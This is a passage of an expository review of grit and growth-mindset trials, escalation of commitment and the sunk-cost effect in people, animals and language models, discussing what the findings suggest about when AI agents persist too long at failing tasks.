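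The researchers made half the children start with the hard grid. If every child had chosen freely, the lessons might have drawn weaker children into the hard grid, and those who failed it in the two groups of schools would not have been comparable. The lessons did not affect success in this first round, so the researchers could compare what children did after failing. The World Bank's *Building Grit in the Classroom and Measuring Changes in it*, a review of an early version of the paper by the economist David McKenzie, gives the main results:

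- Children who had taken the lessons were 14 to 18 percentage points more likely to try the hard grid again after failing it.
- They were 9 to 13 points more likely to choose the hard grid throughout the game. In the other schools, the share choosing it fell from over 70% in the first round to between 27% and 41% in the fifth.
- When the researchers gave children practice material and returned a week later, those who had taken the lessons were 9 to 11 points more likely to solve a hard grid that they had to attempt.

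Whether the children should have persisted depended on how much practice would help them. A one-in-four chance of four prizes is worth one prize on average, the same as the easy grid, and a child who has just failed probably has a lower chance. But if practice raises her chance to 35%, the hard grid is worth 1.4 prizes on average. The children who had taken the lessons won more prizes in total, and in the later rounds they were more likely to make the choice that the researchers predicted would win them the most. The lessons seem to have encouraged useful persistence. Because practice could improve the children's chances, the game doesn't show whether they would also have persisted at a hopeless task.

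Four months after the lessons, the children scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than others on a mathematics test and 0.13 higher on a Turkish test. Alan and colleagues still found a gain of about 0.2 in mathematics among the children they followed for two and a half years. McKenzie reports that the gain in Turkish seemed to have faded.

The lessons also affected behavior other than persistence. J-PAL reports that 34% of girls in the comparison schools chose to compete against another child for higher pay on an addition task, and that the lessons raised this by 14 percentage points. Children who had taken the lessons were as generous as others to children who had not had a chance to play the grid game, but less generous to children who had played and failed. In the comparison schools, 36% gave something to children who had failed, and the lessons lowered this by 11 percentage points. Children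 who learn that effort brings success may conclude that people who fail didn't try.

The results are strong, though they come from only two samples in one city, and the smaller one had eight schools with the program and eight without. The findings held up under a statistical test suited to small numbers of schools. About 20% of children were absent on any given day, but the rate was similar in schools with and without the program.

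Programs elsewhere have done less well. In England, a 2019 trial of teacher-led growth mindset lessons, covering about 5,000 pupils in 101 primary schools, found no extra progress in mathematics or literacy. Many teachers in the comparison schools already knew the theory, which may have hidden an effect. In North Macedonia, Indhira Santos, Angela Duckworth and colleagues tested grit lessons on about 33,000 students in 350 schools. Afterwards, students rated themselves higher on perseverance but lower on consistency of interests, the two components of grit. Grades rose among disadvantaged students.

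### What the trials measured

Growth mindset and grit lessons could change what students say about effort, how they respond to failure in the subject where they practiced, or how they respond to failure in another subject. The table sorts the main results by these outcomes and lists grades and test scores separately, because they depend on ability and teaching as well as persistence.

| Study | What students said | Observed response to failure or difficulty | Grades or test scores |
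|---|---|---|---|
| Dweck, 1975 | Blamed failure more on lack of effort | Kept solving arithmetic problems after failure | Not reported |
| Yeager and colleagues | Less fixed mindset (0.33) | 3 points more took advanced mathematics | Grades up 0.11 among lower achievers |
| Alan and colleagues | Blamed failure more on lack of effort | 14 to 18 points more retried a hard number grid | Mathematics up 0.28, Turkish up 0.13 |
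| Santos and colleagues | More perseverance, less consistency | Not measured | Up among disadvantaged students |

None of these studies observed how students responded to failure in a subject other than mathematics. The closest evidence is the Turkish test scores, which suggest that the effect was weaker and shorter outside arithmetic. Some smaller studies measured only what students said. PsyPost's *Brief intervention boosts grit in teenage boys, study finds* describes a lesson that researchers assessed by repeating grit and mindset questionnaires eight to nine weeks later. Students who have been taught that perseverance is admirable know which answers sound best, so higher scores could mean that they learned the lesson without acting on it.

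### What to expect from agents

The nearest equivalent to a short mindset lesson is light training on text that describes a persistent agent, or on a few examples in which an agent declares that it won't give up. The school evidence suggests that such training would change how an agent describes itself more than how it behaves on tasks. In the national study, the effect on stated belief was three times the effect on grades. Timing may explain part of that gap, since students reported their beliefs straight after the lesson but received their final grades months later. What an agent learns in training doesn't fade with time, although further training can overwrite it.

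Persistence should spread even less to distant tasks. The Istanbul program lasted twelve weeks, with trained teachers and daily praise for effort, and it still produced a smaller gain in Turkish than in mathematics. The program is more like repeated rewards during training than a brief instruction, so developers shouldn't expect a few pages of text to match its effect.

A written instruction to persist differs from a school lesson because an agent rereads it before every step, while a student has to remember the lesson when she gets stuck. This helps to explain how a few sentences can lengthen an agent's run. School lessons are a better guide to what effect remains after developers remove the instruction.

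Developers could test the prediction by adapting the first round of the grid game. They would lightly train one copy of a model to value persistence and leave another unchanged. Both copies would begin the same software repair, and the harness would make the same first attempt fail for each. The developers would count further attempts, repeat the procedure with web research, and ask both copies to rate their own persistence. If the training increased persistence as much in web research as in software repair, the school trials would be a poor guide to agents.

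## Escalation of commitment and sunk costs in people and language models

Grit lessons assume that people give up too soon. Researchers who study business and government decisions have concentrated on the opposite mistake, escalation of commitment, in which people put more resources into a failing course of action, for whatever reason. The sunk-cost effect is narrower. It occurs when people are more willing to continue because they have already spent resources they cannot recover.

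People can escalate their commitment to a failing project without any sunk-cost reasoning. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde, a supersonic airliner, after they knew it would lose money. According to an account in the skeptical essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the British government privately thought the project was a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles prevented either country from pulling out. A minister who keeps funding a project because she expects a lawsuit and a diplomatic quarrel if she cancels is weighing future costs, and need not consider past spending. Sunk costs can also influence people when no project is failing, as when a theatergoer attends more plays because she paid more for her season ticket.

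These two problems need different remedies in AI agents. If an agent continues because of the steps it has already taken, developers could remove the step count from the text it reads. That would not help if the agent continues because its training never rewarded stopping.

### The classic experiments

Barry Staw published the first experiment on escalation in 1976. He asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, and others were told that a predecessor had made the choice. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either improved or declined, and divided another $20 million between the two.

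Students who had made the first choice and seen it turn out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The company had already spent $10 million in every group, so past spending cannot explain the difference. Staw's experiment is therefore evidence that responsibility for a failure makes people escalate, but it does not isolate the sunk-cost effect.

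In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether paying more for theater tickets makes people use more of them. They randomly charged 60 people who had asked for season tickets at a university theater either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used about 4.1 tickets each, while the two discount groups used about 3.3. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed reliably. The buyers asked for tickets before they learned the price, so greater enthusiasm for theater is unlikely to explain why the full-price group went more often.

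Arkes and Blumer also used imaginary scenarios. In one, participants imagined they had bought nonrefundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 participants, 33 chose the more expensive trip, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Sunk Cost Fallacy*.

In the best-known scenario, an airline has spent $10 million developing a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a competitor starts selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. When asked whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing the project, 41 of 48 people (85%) said yes. In another version, the company has not started the project, and an employee proposes spending the last $1 million of its research funds on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 people (17%) said yes to that.

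In the aircraft scenario, the airline that has spent the most is also the closest to finishing, so either factor could influence the decision. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately in 1993, completion had a consistent effect, while spending had little. Some of the 68-point gap may therefore reflect a wish to finish.

### How well the findings hold up

Published experiments together give fairly strong evidence for the sunk cost effect. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation and found that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect that was stronger for information technology projects.

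Another analysis, of 98 effect sizes, separated decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project. It found a clear sunk-cost effect overall, but the size varied with the kind of decision. For decisions about use, the effect weakened with time, as it did at the theater. The effect may also depend on the resource spent. Dilip Soman reported in 2001 that people respond less to time they have spent than to money, a finding that Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) revisited in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. An agent's past steps are more like time than money, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect.

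Staw's result has been harder to repeat. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a 2022 attempt as mixed in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

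Experiments with real money have also given weaker evidence of the sunk-cost effect than imaginary scenarios. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) describes a 1991 lottery experiment in which the effect almost disappeared when the researchers made it obvious that the money was gone. A 2007 experiment designed to find the effect was mostly inconclusive.

Past spending can even make people quit sooner. Chip Heath sold people bets that they could repeat until one paid off. Many stopped once their total losses equaled the prize, although the next bet was as good as the first. In a survey of petroleum geologists, those told that more wells had come up dry were less willing to keep exploring. That may have been sound judgment, since a dry well is evidence about the next one.

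People therefore respond to sunk costs in many scenarios, but being responsible for a failure does not reliably make them escalate. Either tendency can shrink or reverse when the facts are clear. A language model that doesn't escalate in a business scenario may not differ much from people given the same scenario.

### Why people carry on

Staw attributed his result to self-justification, in which people keep funding a project they chose because stopping would mean admitting that they chose badly. This fits the finding that people invest more when they are responsible for the original choice, but it depends on an experiment that others have struggled to repeat. Researchers have also found little evidence that people responsible for the original choice keep escalating over a series of decisions.

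Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Quitting makes a possible loss certain. But loss aversion alone can't explain why people put more money into a failing investment, because a failed second investment makes the loss larger. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, also holds that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before.

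Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size. A manager who has lost 100 can quit, with a pain of 10, or spend 10 more for an 8% chance of recovering all 110. The bet costs 10 and returns only 8.8 on average, but its expected pain is 0.92 × √110, or about 9.6, so she continues. Someone who has lost nothing, and whose pleasure in a gain is also its square root, would refuse the same bet, because its value to them is 0.08 × √100 − 0.92 × √10, or about −2.1. The manager accepts it because losing another 10 hurts less when she has already lost 100.

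Arkes came to favor the explanation that people honor sunk costs because they dislike waste. On this view, they learn early not to waste things and then apply the rule where it doesn't belong, as when they finish a project nobody needs so that the money won't have been "wasted". *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 and reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, people rated minimizing waste as the most important reason for their choice.

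People may also escalate because they want to look consistent to others. In some experiments, however, they were as likely to escalate in private as in public, perhaps because they had already absorbed how others would judge them. It is also unclear whether managers can reduce escalation by judging people on how they reached a decision instead of on how it turned out. Itamar Simonson and Staw proposed this in 1992, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, which failed.

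Bad news may also make people want to act, even if they aren't concerned about past spending. In four experiments, people escalated more when continuing was described as taking action and stopping as doing nothing than when the descriptions were reversed, with an effect size of 0.37.

### When past spending is a reason to continue

Some economists argue that people who seem to commit the sunk-cost fallacy are often behaving sensibly, for example by protecting their reputations. If clients and employers see a canceled project as a sign of poor judgment, a manager may do better to finish it even if it loses money. The damage to her reputation would come in the future, so she should count it. Her employer, who pays for the project, may still be worse off.

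Another argument is that past investment can be evidence about whether to continue. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon point out that a project is often closer to completion after a lot of work. Suppose a job needs between one and ten steps, with each number equally likely. At the start, the chance that the next step will finish it is 1 in 10. After five steps it is 1 in 5, and after nine it is certain. If the chance were 1 in 10 at every step, past steps would not matter. And if some jobs are hopeless, as in the worked example of an agent deciding when to quit, each failure makes the next attempt less promising. Past effort can therefore be a reason to continue, a reason to stop, or irrelevant, depending on the type of job.

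*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* adds that people who always leave for the best-looking new project may never finish anything, especially if they are too optimistic about new ones. They also never learn what a completed project is worth. These arguments explain why some attachment to past choices can be useful, but they don't justify continuing when someone already knows that the remaining cost exceeds the remaining benefit.

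### Spending as a substitute for memory

Baliga and Ely propose that people use past spending to make up for what they have forgotten. In their model, an investor learns a project's value and starting cost, then decides whether to start it. Later she learns what it costs to complete. If she remembers the project's value, she should complete it whenever that value exceeds the remaining cost, regardless of the starting cost.

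Suppose she remembers only the starting cost. A high starting cost implies that the project looked valuable, or she wouldn't have paid it. This is a reason to continue, which Baliga and Ely call the Concorde effect. But a high starting cost may also be a sign that later costs will be high, which is a reason to stop. They call this the pro-rata effect.

They tested the model with 100 business students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to complete, with equal odds in each case. The students made all their starting decisions first and returned later to decide which projects to complete. When they returned, they saw two possible values for each project and a reminder of what they had paid to start it. Sometimes the two values were the same, so the students knew what the project was worth, but when one was 7 and the other 12, they had to remember which was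 right.

A project worth 7 that costs 6 to start can at best break even (7 − 6 − 1 = 0), so a careful student would not start one. If she has paid 6 to start a project, it must therefore be worth 12, and she should complete it even at a cost of 10. If she paid only 1, the project could be worth 7 or 12, an average of 9.5, so she should not pay 10 to complete it. The table shows how often students completed projects when completion cost 10.

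| What the student knew | Paid 1 to start | Paid 6 to start | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project was worth 12 | 90% | 58% | Always complete |
| It was worth 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% | Complete only after paying 6 |

Uncertainty about the value changed the direction of the effect. Students who had paid more to start were about 33 percentage points less likely to finish when they knew the value, but 9 points more likely when they had to remember it. The combined shift of about 41 points was highly significant, but the 9-point difference alone was not (p = 0.18).

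These results only partly support the model. It predicts no difference when students know the value, but the difference was large, which suggests that many of them added the starting cost to the remaining cost. It also predicts that students who had paid 6 and forgotten the value would complete every project, but fewer than half did. Baliga and Ely suggest that people switch between rules of thumb depending on the situation, which their model does not include.

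The model has a direct parallel in AI agents. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so in a long run the harness may replace the older part of the record with a summary. The summary might mention that 140 steps have gone into rewriting one component but omit the reason for the rewrite, or which tests showed that it was failing. The agent then knows how much work it has done but not why, much like the students in the second stage. An agent that takes over another's unfinished work is in a similar position. Baliga and Ely give the example of Lou Gerstner, who became head of IBM in 1993 and at first continued his predecessor's much-criticized restructuring plan.

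By this reasoning, an agent could sensibly treat 140 steps as a sign that the rewrite was worth doing, but only if the earlier steps reflected a judgment about the rewrite's value. Suppose the students had started every project, including those worth 7 that cost 6 to start. Having paid 6 would then not have been evidence of a project's value. The average value would again be 9.5, so completing for 10 would lose 0.5 on average. An agent trained without any penalty for extra steps may be in this situation, since it would have spent many steps on a bad plan too.

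Researchers could test for the effect by giving copies of an agent the same half-finished, failing repair with different summaries. One summary would include the number of steps already taken, another would omit it, and a third would include the number and the original reasons. If the step count lengthened runs only when the reasons were missing, limited memory would be the likely cause, and harness designers could reduce the problem by preserving the reasons.

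### Staw's experiment with a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model, with four versions of Staw's task. The first version had 2,000 trials. In each, the model either chose which division got the first $10 million or learned that a predecessor had chosen, and then divided another $20 million between the divisions. The table compares the model's average allocation to the division funded first with the average for Staw's students.

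| Situation | Staw's students, approximate | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first choice, division declined | $13 million | $4.65 million |
| Predecessor chose, division declined | $9 million | $5.18 million |
| Made the first choice, division improved | $9 million | $14.41 million |
| Predecessor chose, division improved | $8 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave more money to divisions with good results. It gave a declining division slightly less if it had made the first choice itself, the opposite of what Staw found. Staw had students who had made the first choice write their names on the case materials, while Barkett and colleagues told the model in that position that management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. That warning may have contributed to the difference by encouraging a more careful analysis.

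In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice president on his plan. It never agreed when he wanted to put more money into a division that had declined. But it also agreed to a shift away from such a division only 12.6% of the time, so it may tend to reject any one-sided plan. Still, these 4,000 trials show little escalation when the model decides or advises alone.

The pattern changed in 500 trials in which two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had declined. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 46.2% of trials when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when the copies were equals. Equal copies may persuade each other to continue, which would matter for companies that run several agents together.

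These figures need confirmation, however. Barkett and colleagues report an average share of money for each arrangement that is identical to its escalation rate, and the overall average, 0.487, could not come from the two averages. The share of money that went to the failing division is therefore unclear. Their discussion also calls the model's behavior in this part of the study rational, which conflicts with an escalation rate of 99.2%.

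In the last 2,000 trials, o4-mini played a vice president who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

The experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't show which of them mattered or how much the model would have given otherwise. The vice president also had financial reasons to favor his division, so the model may have played the character accurately without reasoning about sunk costs. The reported quartiles imply that about half of the answers were one of two amounts, 64.61% or 83.60%, so the 2,000 trials provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent answers would.

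### Slow to leave a losing option

Instead of asking models about a story, other researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 a reversal-learning task and compared them with people. In this kind of task, a player chooses repeatedly between options that pay off at different rates. After a while the better option becomes the worse one without warning, and a good player notices the losses and switches.

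DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 almost always stayed with an option after a win but switched after a loss much less often than people did. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most rigid. It was slow to learn which option was better and then stuck with its choice long after the other option had become better. Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 adapted faster but were still less sensitive to losses than people. Rigid models did not always win fewer points in total, so a good overall score could hide their rigidity.

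The researchers fitted learning models to the choices and found three possible causes. One is that losses change the model's estimates too little. Suppose the model values one option at 0.8 and the other at 0.4. If each loss reduces the first value by 30%, two losses bring it below 0.4, but if each loss reduces it by only 5%, it takes 14. Another cause is that the model nearly always picks the option with the higher estimate, however small the difference, and so rarely discovers that the other has improved. The third is that its estimate of the option it doesn't choose falls too far, leaving a wide gap to close after the reversal.

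*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports similar behavior in older models on tasks without reversals. When two options were equally good, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Staying is no worse than switching when the options are equal, so this alone is not a mistake. When one option was better, Gemini-2.5 switched after 1% of losses with the randomness of its answers set low and after 51% with it set high. Developers can therefore change how rigid a model looks without further training.

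Language models can also stick with their current goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models could leave a goal for a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. On the study's measure of bias toward the current goal, GPT-5 averaged 4.55, people 3.17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49, so models can be more or less biased than people.

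None of these tasks shows a sunk-cost effect. The players had no large investment to protect, and a model that learns too slowly from losses would stay too long however much it had invested. When an agent persists too long on a repair, slow learning from failure may be a more likely cause than attachment to past steps.

### Models that know the experiments

Language models learn from text that describes the classic experiments and their results. A model that recognizes one of these experiments might act like a typical participant, or it might give the answer that textbooks recommend. The textbook answer seems more likely with sunk costs, because most writing on the subject warns readers to ignore them. If so, a model could pass the aircraft test and still persist too long in a software repair that doesn't resemble the textbook case.

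Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate a model's knowledge of an experiment from a real tendency toward the behavior it tests. He varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it used the textbook version or one with invented content. In a famous conformity experiment, people give an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the room has. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt left out the experiment's name, but it conformed 83.3% of the time on the textbook version when the prompt included it.

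Bose found almost no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B across 12 combinations of prompt, content and personality, with 160 answers in each. Mentioning a prior investment made no difference in nine combinations and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three. The comparable effect in people is about 35 points. But Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so a moderate bias would have had little chance to show.

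Past spending can affect a model even when it always gives the right answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on the original Arkes and Blumer question and an edited version. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 answers, but in the original version, the probability it assigned to investing rose from 1.00% without prior spending to 7.12% or 5.92% with it, depending on the order of the options. In the edited version, the probability rose from zero to more than 9%. The effect was larger in the edited version, so memory of the original text is unlikely to have caused it.

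Prompts that warn a model against biased reasoning may not correct sunk-cost reasoning. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgment problems that included sunk costs, although they helped with some other biases. The study covered GPT-4o-mini and two other older models and did not report sunk costs separately in that comparison.

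Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Barkett and colleagues used only o4-mini, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models. The finding that models refuse to fund a failing division in a written scenario probably still holds, since it also appeared in gpt-oss-120B and Jev. The results for cooperating copies and for slow switching are less certain, because they may depend on the model and its settings.

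The small shift in Jev's probabilities could also matter more over many steps than in a single answer. An agent with a 10% chance of stopping at each step takes 10 steps on average. If the steps already taken lowered that chance by six points, to 4%, it would average 25. Jev answered a single question about an imaginary investment, so the experiment can't establish whether past effort affects an agent this way in the middle of a task.

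## Sunk costs in animals and the Concorde fallacy

Most explanations of why people honor sunk costs involve human concerns, such as justifying a decision to others or not wanting to waste money. Animals don't have to justify their decisions, and nobody teaches them that waste is wrong. If they also persist because of the time or effort they have already put in, the cause must be something simpler, which an AI agent might share. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether animals do this, and much of the argument is about how to tell.

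### Where the name comes from

In 1972, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that mothers desert their young less often than fathers do partly because a mother has already invested more, so she would lose more by leaving. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle objected in 1976 that a parent should decide by what it can still gain, regardless of what it has already invested. Coleman and Gross (1991) credit them with first comparing Trivers's argument to the British government's spending on Concorde. The phrase "commit the Concorde fallacy" came soon afterwards, and biologists use it for animals that behave as if past investment were a reason to continue.

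Suppose a parent can feed only one of two chicks, an older one that needs another 10 days of care or a younger one that needs 30. The parent has invested more in the older chick, but a parent that ignored past investment would also choose it, because it needs less further care. Kokko and Jennions point out that Trivers's argument can be restated similarly when past investment affects future payoffs. A mother who has worn herself out on this brood may have less chance of raising another, which is a good reason to stay with it.

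Curio (1987) described how an animal's past investment in a task and its expected benefits rise together as the task nears completion, so researchers have to separate the two to find out which one the animal responds to.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a 1991 experiment in which Maestripieri and Alleva tested whether mouse mothers defend their pups according to past investment or current litter size. They put a male intruder in with mothers that had been nursing for eight days. Mothers with eight pups defended them more vigorously than mothers with four. Some of the mothers with four had nursed eight until a few hours earlier, and so had invested much more, but they were no more aggressive than mothers that had nursed four all along.

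### Why a wasp might count only her own catch

Dawkins and Brockmann (1980), in *Do digger wasps commit the Concorde fallacy?*, found that digger wasps did seem to commit the fallacy. A female stocks a burrow with paralyzed katydids (insects related to crickets) as food for her young. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow and fight over it. The winner gets all the katydids, whoever caught them, so the burrow is worth the same to both. But each wasp fought according to how many katydids she had brought herself. The one that had brought fewer was more likely to give up, as Fagerström (1982), in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy*, also notes.

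This may still be a good rule for a wasp that cannot count the katydids in the burrow. Suppose rivals bring two on average. A wasp that has brought four should then expect six in the burrow, and a wasp that has brought one should expect three. If these two meet, the burrow holds five, and the second wasp gives up too easily. Over many fights, however, each katydid a wasp has brought raises the expected total by one, so her own catch is a useful guide to what she is fighting for. Baliga and Ely's students were in a similar position when they remembered what they had paid for a project but not what it was worth.

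### Whether only people do it

In 1999, Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed the animal studies and concluded that none showed an unambiguous Concorde fallacy. They attributed the wasps' behavior to what wasps can perceive. Savannah sparrows defend their nests more fiercely as hatching approaches, but by then the young need less further care. Cichlid fish that have bred successfully fight predators harder, but they may simply be healthier. Arkes and Ayton attributed the fallacy in humans to the rule against waste, which animals and young children haven't learned.

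The part about children has not held up well. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a 1993 study of 101 children aged 5 to 12, in which about 30% committed the fallacy regardless of age. In a 2004 study, the share of answers that avoided it rose from 16% in the youngest group to 37% among adults. If a rule against waste were the main cause of the fallacy, that share should instead fall as children learn the rule.

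Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino challenged the claim about animals in a different way, reporting in 2005 that pigeons would keep working at a task long after they should have abandoned it. *The role of discriminative stimuli in the sunk cost effect* (2007) describes the experiment again. Each pigeon could peck a food key or an escape key. Food came after 10 pecks on the food key in half the trials and after 40, 80 or 160 in the rest, and the bird didn't know how many a trial would take. One peck on the escape key canceled the trial and started a new one.

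| Pecks so far without food | Pecks the trial may require | Average number still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 40, 80 or 160 | 45 |
| 10 | 40, 80 or 160 | 70 |
| 40 | 80 or 160 | 80 |
| 80 | 160 | 80 |

After ten unrewarded pecks, a bird should therefore escape. A bird that always does this averages 21 pecks per food reward, compared with 45 for a bird that finishes every trial.

The researchers first made the food key change color when the prospects changed, from white to red after 10 pecks, to blue after 40 and to green after 80. In the sessions with surviving data, all four pigeons escaped every time the key turned red. When the key stayed white throughout, three of the four finished at least 97% of the long trials, and the fourth finished no more than 4%.

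Navarro and Fantino conclude that animals persist in a losing course when they cannot tell that it has become one. On this explanation, the pigeons' earlier pecks did not cause them to persist. The color changes did not alter how much effort the birds had already made, so past effort alone can't explain why they stayed. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, nevertheless counts the result as a sunk cost fallacy in animals. The disagreement is partly about words, since "sunk cost effect" can mean any persistence after investment or only persistence caused by it.

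Signals had a weaker effect on people. Navarro and Fantino gave 68 students a version of the task with imaginary money. In the second session, students without color-change signals finished 57% of the long trials on average, and students with them finished 35%. Of the 39 students without signals, 14 never used the escape key, although the screen always showed what the key did.

Birds that have learned to escape long trials may do so more readily later. Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012), in *Providing a reinforcement history that reduces the sunk cost effect*, found that four of six pigeons kept finishing long trials even when escaping would have saved them an average of 99 pecks before the next food. The researchers then made escaping much more favorable for those four until they escaped consistently. Afterward, the birds were less likely to persist in some of the conditions where they had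 often persisted before.

These results suggest that an agent's over-persistence will depend on how clearly its tools signal that prospects have changed. An "access denied" message is like the key turning red, whereas a test that prints the same error at step 10 and step 100 is more like the key that stayed white. Experience of giving up probably matters too, and an agent gets little of it if training never rewards it for abandoning a hopeless task.

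### Food that is worth more after hard work

Past investment can also affect an animal indirectly, by changing how much it values what comes next. White and Magalhães (2015), in *The sunk cost effect in pigeons and people*, report that prior investment biases pigeons' choice between two outcomes. They attribute this to within-trial contrast, in which food seems better after something unpleasant, such as a long stretch of pecking.

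Another explanation is that an animal values an option more if it was in greater need when it learned about it. Suppose the value of an energy reserve is the square root of its size. A meal of 3 units raises a hungry animal's reserve from 1 to 4, and its value from 1 to 2. The same meal raises a well-fed animal's reserve from 16 to 19, and its value from 4 to about 4.4. An animal that remembers these gains will later prefer the option it met when hungry, even though both provide the same meal. Lorena Pompilio, Alex Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer reported a preference of this kind in locusts in 2006. Hard work also uses up energy, so an animal may come to value whatever the work led to more highly, and its later choices can look like a sunk cost effect.

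Either process would be hard to find in an AI agent, which has no energy reserve to run down and gets the same reward for passing tests however long the repair took.

### Waiting in line

The largest claim that animals share the human sunk cost bias came from Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues, who compared mice, rats and people in a 2018 paper in *Science*. The rodents had a limited time to collect food from four "restaurants", each with its own flavor. When an animal entered one, it heard a tone whose pitch indicated how long it would have to wait, between 1 and 30 seconds. It could skip the offer or accept it and start the countdown, and it could still quit during the countdown. People did an equivalent task in which they waited for short videos to download.

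The researchers compared moments when the same wait remained. An animal that has accepted a 15-second offer and waited 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, and so does one that has accepted a 25-second offer and waited 15. An animal that ignored the past should be equally likely to stay in both cases. In all three species, the longer an animal had already waited, the more likely it was to stay.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) argued in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* that this pattern can arise without any sensitivity to past costs. They proposed that an animal wants the reward more on some waits than on others, and gives up early when it wants it less.

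Suppose half of an animal's waits are for a valuable reward and half are for a poor one. Each second, it has a 10% chance of giving up on the valuable reward and a 50% chance of giving up on the poor one, regardless of how long it has already waited. Out of 100 waits, about 36 for the valuable reward and 6 for the poor one remain after three seconds.

| Seconds already waited | Share of remaining waits that are valuable | Chance of staying another second |
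|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 64% | 76% |
| 3 | 85% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 90% |

The chance of staying rises from 70% to about 84% in three seconds because most of the poor waits have ended. Statisticians call this attrition bias, which also occurs in medical trials when patients who are doing badly drop out of one group more than the other. The bias can hide a change in the animals' behavior. If every wait became 14 percentage points more likely to end after the third second, the chance of staying would return to 70%, and an observer would think the animals were no more inclined to quit than at the start.

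The usual way of measuring sunk costs in these tasks introduces the selection. As *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* explains, researchers estimate the effect of five seconds already spent using only the trials that lasted at least five seconds.

Ott and colleagues simulated a million trials of the restaurant task. Their simulated animal was willing to wait 18 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and it accepted an offer if its willingness at that moment exceeded the wait. Its willingness then drifted at random, and it quit if this fell below the time left. It accepted a 15-second offer about 73% of the time but a 25-second offer only about 8% of the time, when its willingness was unusually high. With 10 seconds left, its willingness was therefore higher on average if it had accepted the longer offer. The simulation reproduced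 the pattern that Sweis and colleagues had reported. Ott and colleagues think the same problem may affect Watzek and Brosnan's *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* (2020), in which monkeys that had followed a moving target for longer were more likely to finish the trial.

### The reply from the restaurant researchers

Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) disputed this explanation in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. When they made the simulated animals accept every offer, which removes the selection at the entrance, the pattern was just as strong. They traced it to two features of the simulation. The willingness an animal needs to stay falls by one second every second, and its actual willingness can drift upward without limit. Both make quitting less likely as time passes, which they regard as sensitivity to sunk costs by definition.

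This part of the reply is unconvincing. The willingness an animal needs to stay falls because less waiting remains, and with 10 seconds left it is the same whether the animal has already waited 5 seconds or 15. Selection also continues when animals accept every offer, because those whose willingness drifts down still leave. The ones that remain are mostly those whose willingness was high or has drifted up. Redish and colleagues measured selection only by the animals' initial willingness, which misses this drift.

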